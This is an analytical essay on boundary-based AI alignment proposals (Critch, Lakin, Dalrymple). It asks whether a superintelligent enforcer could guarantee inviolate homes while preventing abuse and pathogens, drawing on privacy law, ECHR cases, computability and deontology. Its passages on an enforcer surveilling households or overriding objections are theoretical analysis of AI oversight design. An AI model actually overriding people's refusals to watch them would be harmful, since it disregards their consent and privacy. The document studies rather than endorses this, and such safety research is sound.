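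Harm done with old information doesn't count as a boundary crossing either. A reader of Lakin's post on safety imagined a case in which Bob knew Steve before anyone built an enforcer. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without telling him. He can do this from memory, so he needs no access to anything inside Steve's boundary.

It isn't even clear what counts as an action. Critch's definition covers boundary features that the interior mainly controls, and the light leaving a window at night depends mostly on what is happening in the room. If that light is an action, a stranger can look in without causing exfiltration. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, treats the brain waves that spread beyond a person's head as leakage. But *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* (2026), an essay on how AI will change what people can expect to hide, points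 out that an ordinary camera can detect someone's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of the face, and that changes in heartbeat reveal something about thoughts. These colour changes are involuntary, but the interior controls them. Whether reading a pulse this way is exfiltration depends on which boundary features one counts as actions.

The same essay gives examples of how much people reveal without anyone looking inside. In 2018, Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to guess sexual orientation from dating photographs. On a sample with equal numbers of gay and straight people, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. If the errors were evenly spread between the two groups, the network got about 0.28 bits of information from each photograph and the judges about 0.03. Critics replied that the network mostly picked up styling, such as haircuts, which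 people can change. That would make the signal more clearly an action in Critch's sense, and so even less a case of exfiltration. A commenter on the essay cites the journalist Kelsey Piper's discovery that the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably identify her as the author of text she hadn't published.

A superintelligence could presumably infer far more. Someone growing a pathogen could avoid detection only by behaving exactly like a baker, and few people could keep that up while an observer noticed everything they bought, wrote and threw away.

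People seem to mind when others infer things about them. Lakin remarks that someone who thought others were close to predicting her well, and didn't want that, would probably take evasive action. Another commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* already does this. He puts uncharacteristic phrases into his online comments to confuse any system that tries to match them, even though this makes his grammar somewhat worse.

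In the dialogue with Dalrymple, Lakin made the more radical claim that others are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. Dalrymple had suggested that an AI could use boundaries to pick out the humans in the world and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it understood their insides so well that it more naturally saw them as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Lakin replied that if you had a detailed brain scan of someone and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective, and "the boundaries abstraction falls apart".

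Taking such a scan would normally count as exfiltration, but running the simulation afterwards would not, because $E$ would already contain everything the simulation needs. An enforcer that built an equally good model from someone's purchases, messages and footsteps might never cause any exfiltration. If Lakin is right, the enforcer would still have ended that person's sovereignty from its own perspective. Dalrymple's suggestion doesn't prevent this, because it would limit only how the AI treats people it can predict.

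So under Critch's formula, an enforcer could comply with premise 5 and still know what is in the flask. This would preserve the guarantee in many cases, but only by using "inviolate" in a sense that most householders wouldn't recognise.

### One direction or both

The argument also assumes that the enforcer's promise covers exfiltration, and it is doubtful whether Lakin's or Dalrymple's does. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. He adds in a footnote that avoiding exfiltration might also be preferable, but doubts that anyone except the person concerned could reasonably prevent it. In his later post on safety, he takes low infiltration as the sign that nobody has pierced a membrane, and asks in brackets whether tracking exfiltration might also be useful. He equates exfiltration with a loss of privacy and writes that he needs to think about it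 more. This is hard to reconcile with *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, where he counts read privileges as half of a boundary.

Dalrymple's position is less clear. In the dialogue, he describes his goal as formalising injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He doesn't list privacy, although spying might count as disrespecting autonomy. But in his answers to the questions under Lakin's post, he defines piercing in a way that seems to cover both directions. To pierce a boundary, on this definition, is to make the simplified model that contains it predict worse than it otherwise would, compared with the best model that has the same parts but allows any causal influence across the boundary. A hidden camera does this, because the simplified model cannot account for the match between the enforcer's files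 and what happens in the spare room.

The seven cases he was answering don't test this reading, because none of them involves watching. They concern things done to a person or withheld from her. He thought that enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside probably pierces her boundary, but that destroying her food sources almost surely doesn't. Critch's account of how an AI should let people correct it, which the compilation reproduces, also concerns inflow. Under that account, the AI must not mess with a human's perceptions, actions or viscera in ways that diminish her ability to decide, so an AI that read her every thought without altering any would comply.

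If the promise covers only infiltration, premise 5 fails for an enforcer that watches without touching anything, and the contradiction disappears. The enforcer could then observe every bedroom on Earth without breaking the promise. If the promise also covers exfiltration, the contradiction remains wherever the enforcer can't infer enough from outside.

Neither promise can require exactly zero, since every real boundary leaks. Lakin notes that airborne viruses can affect him in ways he can't control, so a single infection would break a promise of zero infiltration. The enforcer needs a threshold, and neither Lakin nor Dalrymple gives a number. With a threshold for exfiltration, a silent alarm that leaks a few millionths of a bit might be acceptable where a camera isn't.

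One could also rank violations by how serious they are. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) distinguishes acts that merely violate a boundary, such as stealing something from a house, from acts that destroy it, such as burning the house down, and considers it more important to prevent the second. Covert watching would presumably be a mere violation, like the theft or another of the post's examples, injecting someone with harmless saline. An enforcer that accepted this ranking could watch homes to prevent arson, but the watching would itself violate boundaries, so the enforcer couldn't promise that there would be no violations.

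### Boundaries that move

All of this assumes the enforcer knows where each boundary is. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023), alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that Markov blankets can't describe the boundary of something that moves. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

It starts by modeling the world as a network of variables, each giving the physical state of one small region at one time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. Suppose a woman leaves her house and turns left if she hears a bus and right if she doesn't. A blanket wide enough for both routes also encloses a lot of empty pavement. If it encloses only the places where she is certain to be, she is outside it as soon as she turns.

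A Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome, so waiting to see which way the woman goes doesn't help. Once every variable has a known value, learning one can't change the probabilities of the others, so any set would count as a blanket. A model could use a single variable to stand for her wherever she goes, but whoever built it would already have had to work out which parts of the world are her.

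John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket doesn't have to be a set of the network's own variables. It can be any quantity, as long as the inside and the outside are independent given its value. "The temperature of her skin" is such a quantity, and it stays well defined when she turns left, even though her skin is now somewhere else. Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed", but he still saw a drawback, because a blanket that isn't made of parts of a causal network may lack the causal properties Critch needs to separate perceptions from actions. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about "where the agent is".

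Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, and therefore don't have stable Markov blankets. Wentworth's reply can accommodate some of this, since "her skin" can refer to different cells from one month to the next. But an enforcer can't rely on a list of parts it learned once.

The objection in its original form therefore does not prove that nobody can define such boundaries. A practical problem remains for the enforcer, which has to know where the woman's skin is in order to keep a knife out of it. Even if the boundary is defined to move with her, the enforcer still has to find out where she is.

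### Finding every boundary

Lakin summarised the programme as locating the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protecting them, and Dalrymple agreed. For the first step, Lakin suggests causal discovery, which uses data to work out which things influence which others. An enforcer could learn what human boundaries are like in general by studying volunteers, but it would still need to find each individual boundary and keep finding it.

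Tracking a boundary's position can itself be exfiltration, because boundaries nest. When a person is at home, her skin is a boundary inside the boundary of her house, so its position is part of the house's interior. If the house has a floor area of 100 square metres and she is equally likely to be anywhere in it, locating her to the nearest square metre takes about 6.6 bits, nearly as much as the alarm in the spare room leaks when it goes off. But the alarm leaks that much only from a house with a pathogen in it, whereas an enforcer that tracks everyone's skin extracts this information from every occupied house and needs an update whenever someone moves.

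Knowing who is registered at an address is not enough either, because the enforcer can't guard a boundary it doesn't know exists, such as the skin of a captive in the cellar.

Checking whether a known boundary is intact raises a similar difficulty. The formula for infiltration contains $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$, so an enforcer that calculated it directly would have to observe the interior before and after, causing exfiltration in order to detect infiltration. Often it can look at the surface instead, since unbroken skin is good evidence that no blade has gone in, but manipulation leaves no such mark. Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the boundaries concept, because an ad reaches people through their senses in the ordinary way and can still do psychological harm. He suggests one remedy that wouldn't require reading anyone's mind, forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate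 with humans at all, but that would also rule out many harmless conversations.

The enforcer has to follow threats as well as victims. Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) uses the example of a cat and a sword to break a violation into three conditions: there was a sword, it collided with the cat, and the cat failed to defend itself. The enforcer can prevent the violation by removing any one of these conditions. Removing the sword requires finding all the swords, while predicting the collision requires tracking both swords and cats, which makes it the most demanding option for an enforcer that is trying not to observe.

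Improving the victim's defences requires the least observation. Lakin's examples include vaccines, strong encryption and a personal AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages. A vaccine works without anyone knowing where the vaccinated person is. One reader worried that defences also tend to work as weapons, and Lakin shared the worry, though he thought encryption was an exception. A better lock on the front door also wouldn't protect the child in the kitchen, because the attacker is already inside.

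## Violations committed inside a protected domain

The argument's third premise is that people prepare or commit some violations inside protected domains. Dalrymple has a reason to think an enforcer can leave alone much of what happens there. He has remarked that an AI which keeps to boundaries would probably have to leave cancer alone, and Kolly and Segerie explain the plan behind this remark in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*. People would draw up a list of requirements for a powerful AI, most of which would prohibit violating Markov blankets. The list wouldn't need much ethics, because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe, not to make life good.

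Dalrymple also gives an example of how little such an AI would have to understand. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound at your ear below 80 decibels, without needing to know what happens inside it.

Guarding a home from the outside works well for a hermit in a cabin. She may drink too much or ignore a lump in her breast, but nobody has crossed her boundary, so the enforcer has nothing to prevent. (If dust from a factory caused the lump, the violation took place when she breathed in the dust.) The only reason to look inside would be that she might be preparing to harm people elsewhere, for example with a pathogen in the spare room. But if a child lives in the cabin too, the enforcer also has to protect the child, and the person most likely to violate the child's boundary, for example by shouting into the child's ear, is inside as well.

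### A boundary inside a boundary

When a parent hits a child at home, Critch's measure of infiltration depends on whose boundary one uses. If the system is the household, the parent and the child are both in its interior, $V$. The blow starts and ends in $V$, so it causes no infiltration into the household, just as a tumour causes none into a body. If the system is the child, the parent is part of the environment, $E$, and the blow is infiltration. An enforcer that treated the household as the unit would therefore ignore the beating.

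So the enforcer has to know whose boundaries count. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests humans first, then to some degree plants and animals, and maybe nations and institutions. Dalrymple broadly agrees, but the score for his singleton counts only citizens. Under that score, a child who is a citizen counts as much as the householder. The family as such doesn't count, so the house deserves protection only for the sake of the people in it.

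A commenter on the dialogue points out that some boundaries, such as those of communities and property, depend on a choice, because laws and customs about them vary so much. The commenter also asks when a fetus or a baby gets its own boundary, and how much of a toxin one person may give another before it becomes a violation. The carbon dioxide in a person's breath is presumably fine, but the answer is less clear for a little alcohol, or a lot.

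Looking after small children consists largely of crossing their boundaries without their agreement. A parent spoons food into a child's mouth, holds her still for a vaccination and carries her to bed while she screams. Someone has to consent on her behalf, and the obvious candidate is the parent, who is also the person best placed to abuse her unobserved.

According to the law article *It's Complicated*, American officials influenced by liberal theorists such as John Locke treated domestic violence as a private matter. Locke's citizen was the head of a household, so judges recognised a right of privacy only for heads of households. Husbands could once legally beat their wives, and after this became a crime, decades passed before officials seriously tried to enforce the law. An AI that promised to keep "the home" inviolate would repeat the judges' mistake, because in practice the promise would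 benefit whoever controls the home.

Adults who join a closed community, such as a strict religious settlement, are a harder case because they may have agreed to its rules. Nozick allowed communities to restrict their members in ways that a state may not, provided that people can leave. He found children more difficult, since they would somehow have to learn what other ways of life exist, and their community might not want them to. For adults, the enforcer could perhaps watch only the exits to make sure that nobody is locked in. But it could not then distinguish a woman who stays because she is happy from one who stays because the elders have convinced her that the outside world will kill her.

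Forethought avoids this problem by guaranteeing less. A settlement that beats its members would probably not break Forethought's universal code, so the watchman wouldn't have to find out about the beatings.

### Privacy as a shield for abusers

Domestic abuse is the best-studied example of violations inside a protected domain, and feminist scholars have long disagreed about what it implies for privacy. In *The Road Not Taken*, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon (2004) discusses *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 US Supreme Court decision that struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. She welcomed the result but not the reasoning, which relied on people's liberty to do as they wish in private. She would have relied on equality, since the Texas law made the same act legal or criminal depending on the sex of the people involved.

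MacKinnon worries that the law leaves alone what adults do together in private because it presumes they do it freely. But they often have unequal power, and she calls the home the most violent place for women in society. If one person can't easily refuse, "consent" becomes a legal fiction that hides force. A right that keeps the state out then protects the stronger person against the weaker one.

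One of MacKinnon's examples is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's right to possess obscene material at home. She complains that the judges wrote as if Stanley were alone there and never went out, in effect treating him as the hermit in the cabin.

In another of her examples, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father beat his young son Joshua so badly that he caused permanent brain damage, while local officials kept a record of the boy's decline. The Court held that the state had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because his father was not a state official. The case supports premise 3, but it also shows that observation alone doesn't protect anyone, since the officials had good evidence of the abuse and did too little about it.

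MacKinnon wants a law against sex that coercion or inequality has forced on someone, whatever the sex of the people involved. She doesn't conclude that the state should watch every home. One can accept everything she says about the violence behind closed doors and still reject premise 4.

The philosopher and lawyer Anita Allen answered MacKinnon and other critics of privacy in her 1988 book *Uneasy Access*. Its main claim, which Allen (2000) restates in *Gender and Privacy in Cyberspace*, is that American women have had too much of the wrong kinds of privacy. They had plenty of isolation at home and modesty imposed by others, but too little solitude and too few chances to make their own decisions. In *Still Uneasy*, a later retrospective on the book, Allen recalls that MacKinnon had dismissed privacy as "an injury got up as a gift". Allen thought that the feminism of the 1980s went too far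 in dismissing privacy. In her view, women deserve the right kinds of privacy, such as chosen seclusion, intimacy and legal rights to decide about their own lives and health.

Allen took inspiration from Charlotte Perkins Gilman, a late-nineteenth-century writer who distinguished a family's privacy from an individual's. A wife whose husband reads her letters and won't let her go out has almost no privacy of her own, even if her home is well shielded from outsiders. Exposing the home to outsiders wouldn't necessarily give her more.

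MacKinnon and Allen agree that homes can conceal oppression, and Allen says that forms of privacy are only conditional goods. They disagree mainly about whether a right to privacy is worth saving. Gilman's distinction suggests that when the boundary of a house conflicts with the boundary of a person inside it, an enforcer should protect the person. This is a weaker case for a camera in the kitchen than it might seem, because a camera that stops the husband from hitting his wife also records her all day. Allen defines personal privacy as the inaccessibility of a person, her mental states or information about her to other people's senses and surveillance devices, so the camera protects the wife's body but reduces her privacy as well as her husband's.

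### What human rights law requires of a state

The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how far a state must go to protect people from one another. It hears complaints against the countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, states must refrain from harming people and also have "positive obligations" to protect them.

In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil. The school and the family reported a series of incidents to the police, but the teacher eventually shot the boy, wounding him, and killed his father. The Court ruled that a state breaches its duty to protect life in such a case only if:

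- the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person
- they failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have averted the risk.

The judges reasoned that a stricter duty could put an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who must also respect other rights, including privacy. They found that the United Kingdom had not breached its duty to protect life.

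In *Opuz v Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached its duty to protect life. A man repeatedly attacked his wife, Nahide Opuz, and her mother. The women repeatedly withdrew their complaints, they said because he had threatened to kill them, and the authorities dropped several of the cases. He later shot the mother dead. The Court held Turkey responsible because the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures with a real prospect of changing the outcome. It didn't require proof that she would have lived if they had acted. Turkey argued that further intervention would have interfered with the family's private life, but the Court replied that such interference is sometimes necessary to protect others.

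In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), online privacy shielded the suspect. Someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law at the time did not let the police compel the internet provider to identify the culprit. The Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. It said that users can expect confidentiality, but not when that makes it impossible to investigate a crime like this.

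In these judgments, the Court accepts premise 3 but denies that the state must make the promise in premise 1. Authorities who neither knew of a danger nor had reason to know of it have met the *Osman* standard, even if someone dies. The Court did not ask any state to look into homes at random. In all three cases somebody had alerted the authorities, which a small child in a cellar cannot do.

An enforcer would have to decide whether to act when a victim withdraws her complaint, as the women in *Opuz* did. The Court thought prosecutors should sometimes carry on without the victim's support, especially if the violence is serious and likely to continue. *It's Complicated* warns against doing this routinely. It argues that mandatory policies in the United States have become so intrusive that victims, particularly those who are poor or not white, need protection from the state as well. It would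 often respect a victim's choice not to pursue her abuser's arrest and prosecution, and would never require her to testify. To follow both pieces of advice, an enforcer would have to know which victims are choosing freely.

### Minds on private computers

A digital mind, such as a copy of a human brain running as software, could be in a worse position than a child. Lakin compared boundaries to read and write privileges on a computer, and for a digital mind the comparison is literal. Whoever owns the machine can pause the mind, copy it or rewrite its memories without going through anything like its senses. The mind can't block this access or call for help unless the owner lets it.

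Forethought observes that two computers can look the same from space while doing very different jobs. The same is true of a machine under somebody's desk, which might be rendering a film or tormenting a mind. Both jobs use electricity and produce heat. Forethought concludes that its watchman, or a delegate the watchman trusts, would probably have to be able to audit how people use processing power. A footnote compares this to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that he imagined everyone wearing to prevent catastrophes. Forethought hopes its own watchman would need to monitor only large-scale industrial technology.

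That hope is reasonable for a code that forbids astronomical amounts of suffering, which would presumably take an enormous number of computers, but it doesn't help Dalrymple's singleton. If digital minds are citizens, one tormented mind on a computer in a cupboard determines the score of the whole world. The audit therefore has to include every machine big enough to hold a mind, and nobody knows how big that is. It would also read both the owner's files and the mind's thoughts, since they are on the same machine.

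Even if the owner agrees and the enforcer can read every line of code, the enforcer may be unable to work out what the program will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. "Behaviour" here means which outputs a program produces for which inputs.

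A closely related argument is easier to follow. Suppose an inspector can always tell whether a program will ever run a routine called *torture*. If we take any harmless program and add an instruction to run *torture* as soon as it finishes, the new program will run the routine if and only if the original finishes. The inspector could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that, so the inspector can't exist.

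For example, the harmless part could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and finish if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians spent more than 250 years trying to prove it. The inspector would have had to settle the conjecture to approve this program, which is only a few lines long.

These results rule out an inspection method that works for every program, but an inspector can still be right about many programs and admit ignorance about the rest. Strictly speaking, the results apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so one could in principle run it until a state repeats. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

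Instead of predicting what the program will do, the enforcer could also watch it run, as Schneider's monitors do, and halt it just before the *torture* routine starts. That works only if the enforcer can recognise the forbidden step. Real suffering would not be labelled, and two programs could give identical outputs even if only one contained a suffering mind. Rice's theorem doesn't cover that difference, because the outputs are the same. Monitoring would also put a digital mind under total surveillance, since the enforcer would have to watch every step of its life in case something hurt it.

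### Allowing only programs with proofs

Another option is for the enforcer to allow a program only if whoever wants to run it supplies a mathematical proof that it never does anything forbidden. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one only requires mechanically confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the enforcer no longer has to classify every program correctly. It rejects any program without a proof, including many harmless ones.

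Dalrymple's plan does something similar for powerful AIs. As Kolly and Segerie describe it, an AI would come with a certificate proving that it satisfies all the requirements with a probability in some stated range. They mention existing software with formal proofs of correctness, such as seL4 (the core of an operating system) and CompCert (which translates programs into machine code). They also report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022.

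Proofs about such networks are still fairly modest, for example that a slight change to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. A reviewer of the plan, writing under Kolly and Segerie's explanation, doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way. The reviewer also asked how AIs could write software for people to use, and understood Dalrymple to require a proof for everything on the computer.

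A closed computer is in some ways easier to verify than a factory, because a proof about it needs less physics. But the proof still requires a mathematical definition of what is forbidden, and "no mind suffers here" has no such definition. It might be easier to prove that a program is too simple to contain a mind, which would allow software such as spreadsheets to run. Digital minds, however, are the programs least likely to pass that test, so a rule meant to protect them could prevent them from running.

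The rule must also be enforced. Forethought would rely partly on formally verified software to make the enforcer reliable, whereas this scheme would require such software on everyone's computer. If someone can build a machine at home that runs unapproved programs, the enforcer has to find it, which may mean searching the house.

### Telling real consent from coerced consent

An AI that sees everything in a room may still be unable to tell whether a violation is taking place there. A surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut, and sex and rape can involve the same movements. The commenter on Lakin's dialogue with Dalrymple asks whether euthanasia would always count as a violation if bodily boundaries are based on the continuation of life. If it doesn't, whether killing someone is permissible depends on whether she agreed to it, and nobody can undo a mistake.

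In *M.C. v Bulgaria* (2003), which MacKinnon cites, the European Court ruled that states must effectively punish all forms of rape and sexual abuse. Bulgarian prosecutors had dropped a case brought by a 14-year-old girl because they found too little evidence that the men had used force or that she had resisted. The Court said the prosecutors should have examined the surrounding circumstances to find out whether she had consented.

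An enforcer could often do the same without reading anybody's mind. Under MacKinnon's approach, circumstances also matter, such as differences in age or status that make it hard to refuse, and many of these are on record. The law uses an even simpler method for children. Below a certain age, their agreement doesn't count, so no court has to find out what a child was thinking. But this works by forbidding more, and an enforcer that extended it to every couple with unequal incomes would forbid many relationships that both people want.

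Some cases would remain. Suppose two women each withdraw a complaint against her husband. One has changed her mind. The other remembers a threat her husband made a year ago, when nobody else could hear. If they now behave identically, the enforcer can tell them apart only by detecting the memory or the fear inside the second woman's head.

The enforcer could offer voluntary brain scans. A woman who is choosing freely could then prove it. If a husband forced his wife to have a scan, it would expose him, so he would order her to refuse, and her refusal would look just like that of a woman who doesn't want anyone reading her mind.

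## Boundaries as limits on the enforcer or as goals for it

Even if watching a home without consent violates a boundary, an enforcer might do it to prevent something much worse. In chapter 3 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes two ways of taking rights seriously. An agent can aim for as few violations of rights as possible, or it can treat rights as limits on its own conduct. The first approach allows a small violation that would prevent a large one, and the second does not.

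### A camera in Ben's cellar

Anna and Ben are neighbours, and an intruder plans to attack Anna through a passage from Ben's cellar. Ben knows nothing about this and refuses to let the enforcer put a camera there. Without the camera, the enforcer will notice the intruder too late.

Suppose the camera is a violation of size 1 for Ben, the attack would be a violation of size 100 for Anna, and neither of them is short of resources. Dalrymple's scoring rule, which judges a world by its worst-off citizen, then gives

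$$U_{\text{no camera}} = \min(-100,\, 0) = -100, \qquad U_{\text{camera}} = \min(0,\, -1) = -1.$$

An enforcer that maximises this score installs the camera even if Ben objects. If the rule ignored the enforcer's own violations, the camera would carry no penalty, and the enforcer would have even more reason to install it.

Nozick calls the general approach a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but minimises violations instead of maximising happiness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is rampaging through part of a town. Someone who punishes a man he knows to be innocent may calm the mob and so reduce the total number of violations. A utilitarian of rights adds up the violations everyone suffers, whereas Dalrymple's rule depends only on the citizen who suffers most. But under both rules, it makes no difference who commits a violation.

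The alternative is to treat rights as "side constraints". An enforcer bound by them may pursue any goal, but only through actions that violate nobody's rights. It can warn Anna, offer her a stronger door or ask Ben again. If none of that works, it has to let the attack happen.

Neither enforcer can guarantee that nobody will violate a boundary, because the minimising one violates Ben's and the constrained one fails to protect Anna's. The minimising enforcer could still guarantee that it will keep violations as mild as possible, and the constrained one could guarantee that it will never commit one itself.

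### Adding violations up or looking at the worst

Whether a minimising enforcer would watch everybody depends on how it combines violations. The invented figures used earlier amount to one attempted violation a year for every 10,000 households. Suppose the enforcer can prevent these attempts only by watching every household. If it adds violations up, it should watch them all only if an average attempt is worse than a year of surveillance for 10,000 households. Under Dalrymple's rule, the number of households does not matter, and the enforcer should watch them all as long as surveillance is less bad for each citizen than the worst violation it prevents.

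Suppose one citizen suffers a violation of size 50 that the enforcer can't prevent. Because the score is the minimum, it can't rise above −50, so the enforcer loses nothing by imposing violations of up to 50 on everybody else. A tie-breaking rule could fix this by comparing the second-worst-off citizens when two outcomes are equally bad for the worst-off, and so on. The enforcer then wouldn't violate boundaries for no reason, but it would still put the camera in Ben's cellar.

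Nozick considers turning a constraint into a goal by giving the agent's own violations infinite negative weight, so that no amount of protection for Anna can outweigh a violation of Ben. He calls such manoeuvres "gimmicky", partly because the goal must refer to "my doing something". A programmer might not mind that, but infinite weights cause a practical problem. If every action has even a tiny probability of violating a boundary, every action has an expected score of minus infinity, and the enforcer has no basis for choosing between them.

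Boundary theorists have run into the same choice. The reader of Lakin's compilation who brought up surgeons also gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940, which would have violated his boundary but most people would approve of. The person who replied wondered whether the theory would need something like "minimize net boundary violations", but complained that this gets very close to utilitarianism, which they found "gross".

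### Aggressors, bystanders and people used as means

The Hitler example is a poor reason to start minimising, because a constraint against aggression needn't rule out defence. Nozick thinks his own constraint allows force even against an innocent threat, such as a man someone throws down a well onto you. So a constrained enforcer could presumably watch a person who is growing a pathogen to release on a train, even without that person's consent.

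Ben is only a bystander, though. If the enforcer knows that one of 10,000 households is growing a pathogen but not which one, the other 9,999 are bystanders too. They fit Nozick's definition of "innocent shields of threats", people who are not dangerous themselves but who will be harmed by the only means of stopping the danger. His example is innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks. He asks whether one may knowingly injure them and says that any view centred on nonaggression must resolve the question, but he doesn't answer it. A camera does much less harm than shelling a tank, but the enforcer would have to put cameras in 9,999 innocent households to find the guilty one.

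The philosopher William D'Alessandro has pointed out that boundary-based ethics shares a lot with this libertarian tradition. He advised boundary theorists to look at its literature before trying to reinvent everything from scratch. (He also recommended work on republican freedom, according to which an unused power over someone can already make her unfree.)

The overview he recommended, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), describes an influential version of the tradition that wouldn't obviously protect Ben. Its core right is the right not to be used, without consent, merely as a means to someone else's benefit. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it doesn't use the one worker, because it would save the five even if he weren't there. A surgeon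 who kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others does use him, because they need his body.

Ben is like the worker on the other track. If he didn't exist, a camera in the cellar would protect Anna just as well. On this view, the enforcer doesn't use him and may weigh his loss against her gain (unless using someone's cellar counts as using him). But if the intruder had told Ben about the plan and the enforcer read Ben's diary to learn about it, the enforcer would be using Ben, since without him there would be no diary to read. So a right against being used may give more protection to people who know something about a crime than to people whose homes the enforcer merely searches.

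### Why not commit one violation to prevent three?

Suppose three voyeurs are about to hide cameras in three homes, and the enforcer can stop them only by hiding a camera in Ben's. All four violations would be equally bad. If hidden cameras are so terrible, it seems odd to forbid the enforcer from hiding one to prevent three. Nozick raised this difficulty himself, and Samuel Scheffler's later work made it famous as the "paradox of deontology". Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.

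Nozick answers that people lead separate lives. A man who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to spare himself worse pain later. But Ben and his neighbours are not parts of one larger being, so if the enforcer watches Ben to protect them, he bears the burden and they get the benefit.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* treats this as a reason for very strict constraints. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that the discussion moves from "to some extent" to "entirely" without justification. Ben's separate life may well give him some protection against being sacrificed for others, but it doesn't follow that he has complete protection against a camera in his cellar when the alternative is an attack on Anna.

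Many deontologists accept less than complete protection. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, but others think constraints can give way if that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011, *Deontological ethics*). Nozick mentions a possible exception for "catastrophic moral horror" in a footnote and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. With such an exception, the enforcer could watch Ben's cellar to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent an assault. But it would need good evidence of a pandemic before it looked, and it would often get that evidence by looking.

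An exception also makes the word "inviolable" less accurate. Suppose someone lends you a tool but forbids a certain use unless the gain is above a certain amount. Nozick remarks that the object is still a tool, even with respect to that use. Similarly, if an enforcer may watch Ben whenever enough is at stake, his boundary only sets how much must be at stake before the enforcer may watch him.

One could also deny that wrongs add up. Nobody suffers the combined wrong of three hidden cameras, so perhaps three aren't worse than one. Dalrymple's rule already works this way. The worst-off citizen is at −1 whether there is one victim or three, so the enforcer has no reason to hide its own camera. But it also has no reason to stop two of the voyeurs if it can't stop the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in the trolley case. If harms to different people don't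 add up, there is no reason to divert the trolley from the five workers to the one, or to avoid diverting it from the one to the five.

A more popular reply is that duties are personal. Ben's right gives the enforcer a reason not to watch Ben, rather than a reason to reduce the total amount of watching. Critics find this self-absorbed, because the agent lets the world get worse to avoid doing wrong itself. The complaint seems especially apt for a machine that people built to protect them. The duty must also apply to what the enforcer does now. Otherwise the enforcer could watch Ben today to avoid having to watch a hundred people next year.

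The enforcer also has a difficulty that a human passer-by doesn't. Many deontologists think that harming someone is worse than failing to save her, unless you have a special relationship with her. The enforcer has such a relationship with Anna because it promised to protect her and, as a monopolist, prevents her from hiring anyone else to use force on her behalf. If it also promised Ben that it would never spy on him, it can't keep both promises. To avoid this, it would have to promise Anna less from the start, perhaps that it will protect her by every means that doesn't violate anyone else's boundary.

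### Kamm's inviolable persons

Frances Kamm replies to the paradox by focusing on the potential victims. She argues that moral prohibitions give people the status of being inviolable. Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, quotes her view that if morality let us violate some people to minimise violations overall, everyone would be less inviolable, including those we saved. The permission would have this effect even if nobody acted on it.

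The review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with an example about three people, Joe, Jim and Susan. If morality permits an agent to violate Joe's rights to stop similar violations of Jim's and Susan's, all three have a lower status. In the same way, a rule that allows the camera in Ben's cellar also allows one in Anna's whenever someone else is in danger, so Anna is safer from the intruder but has less protection from the enforcer.

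Shelly Kagan and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen object that inviolability isn't the only status worth having, since people could also have the status of being worth saving even when that harms others. A rule that forbids the camera makes Anna more inviolable but gives her less of this second status. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if we may violate people to minimise violations, their overall status needn't fall, because something else may raise it. Insisting that only inviolability matters would beg the question against anyone not already convinced that minimising is wrong.

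Binder (2015), in *The Coptown Case*, goes further and denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted in a utilitarian sum. He also uses cases of punishment under uncertainty to argue that deontologists can't avoid trade-offs. A constrained enforcer that may act against aggressors faces similar uncertainty. It will sometimes mistake an innocent household for a guilty one, so it still has to decide how many such mistakes to risk to stop one attack.

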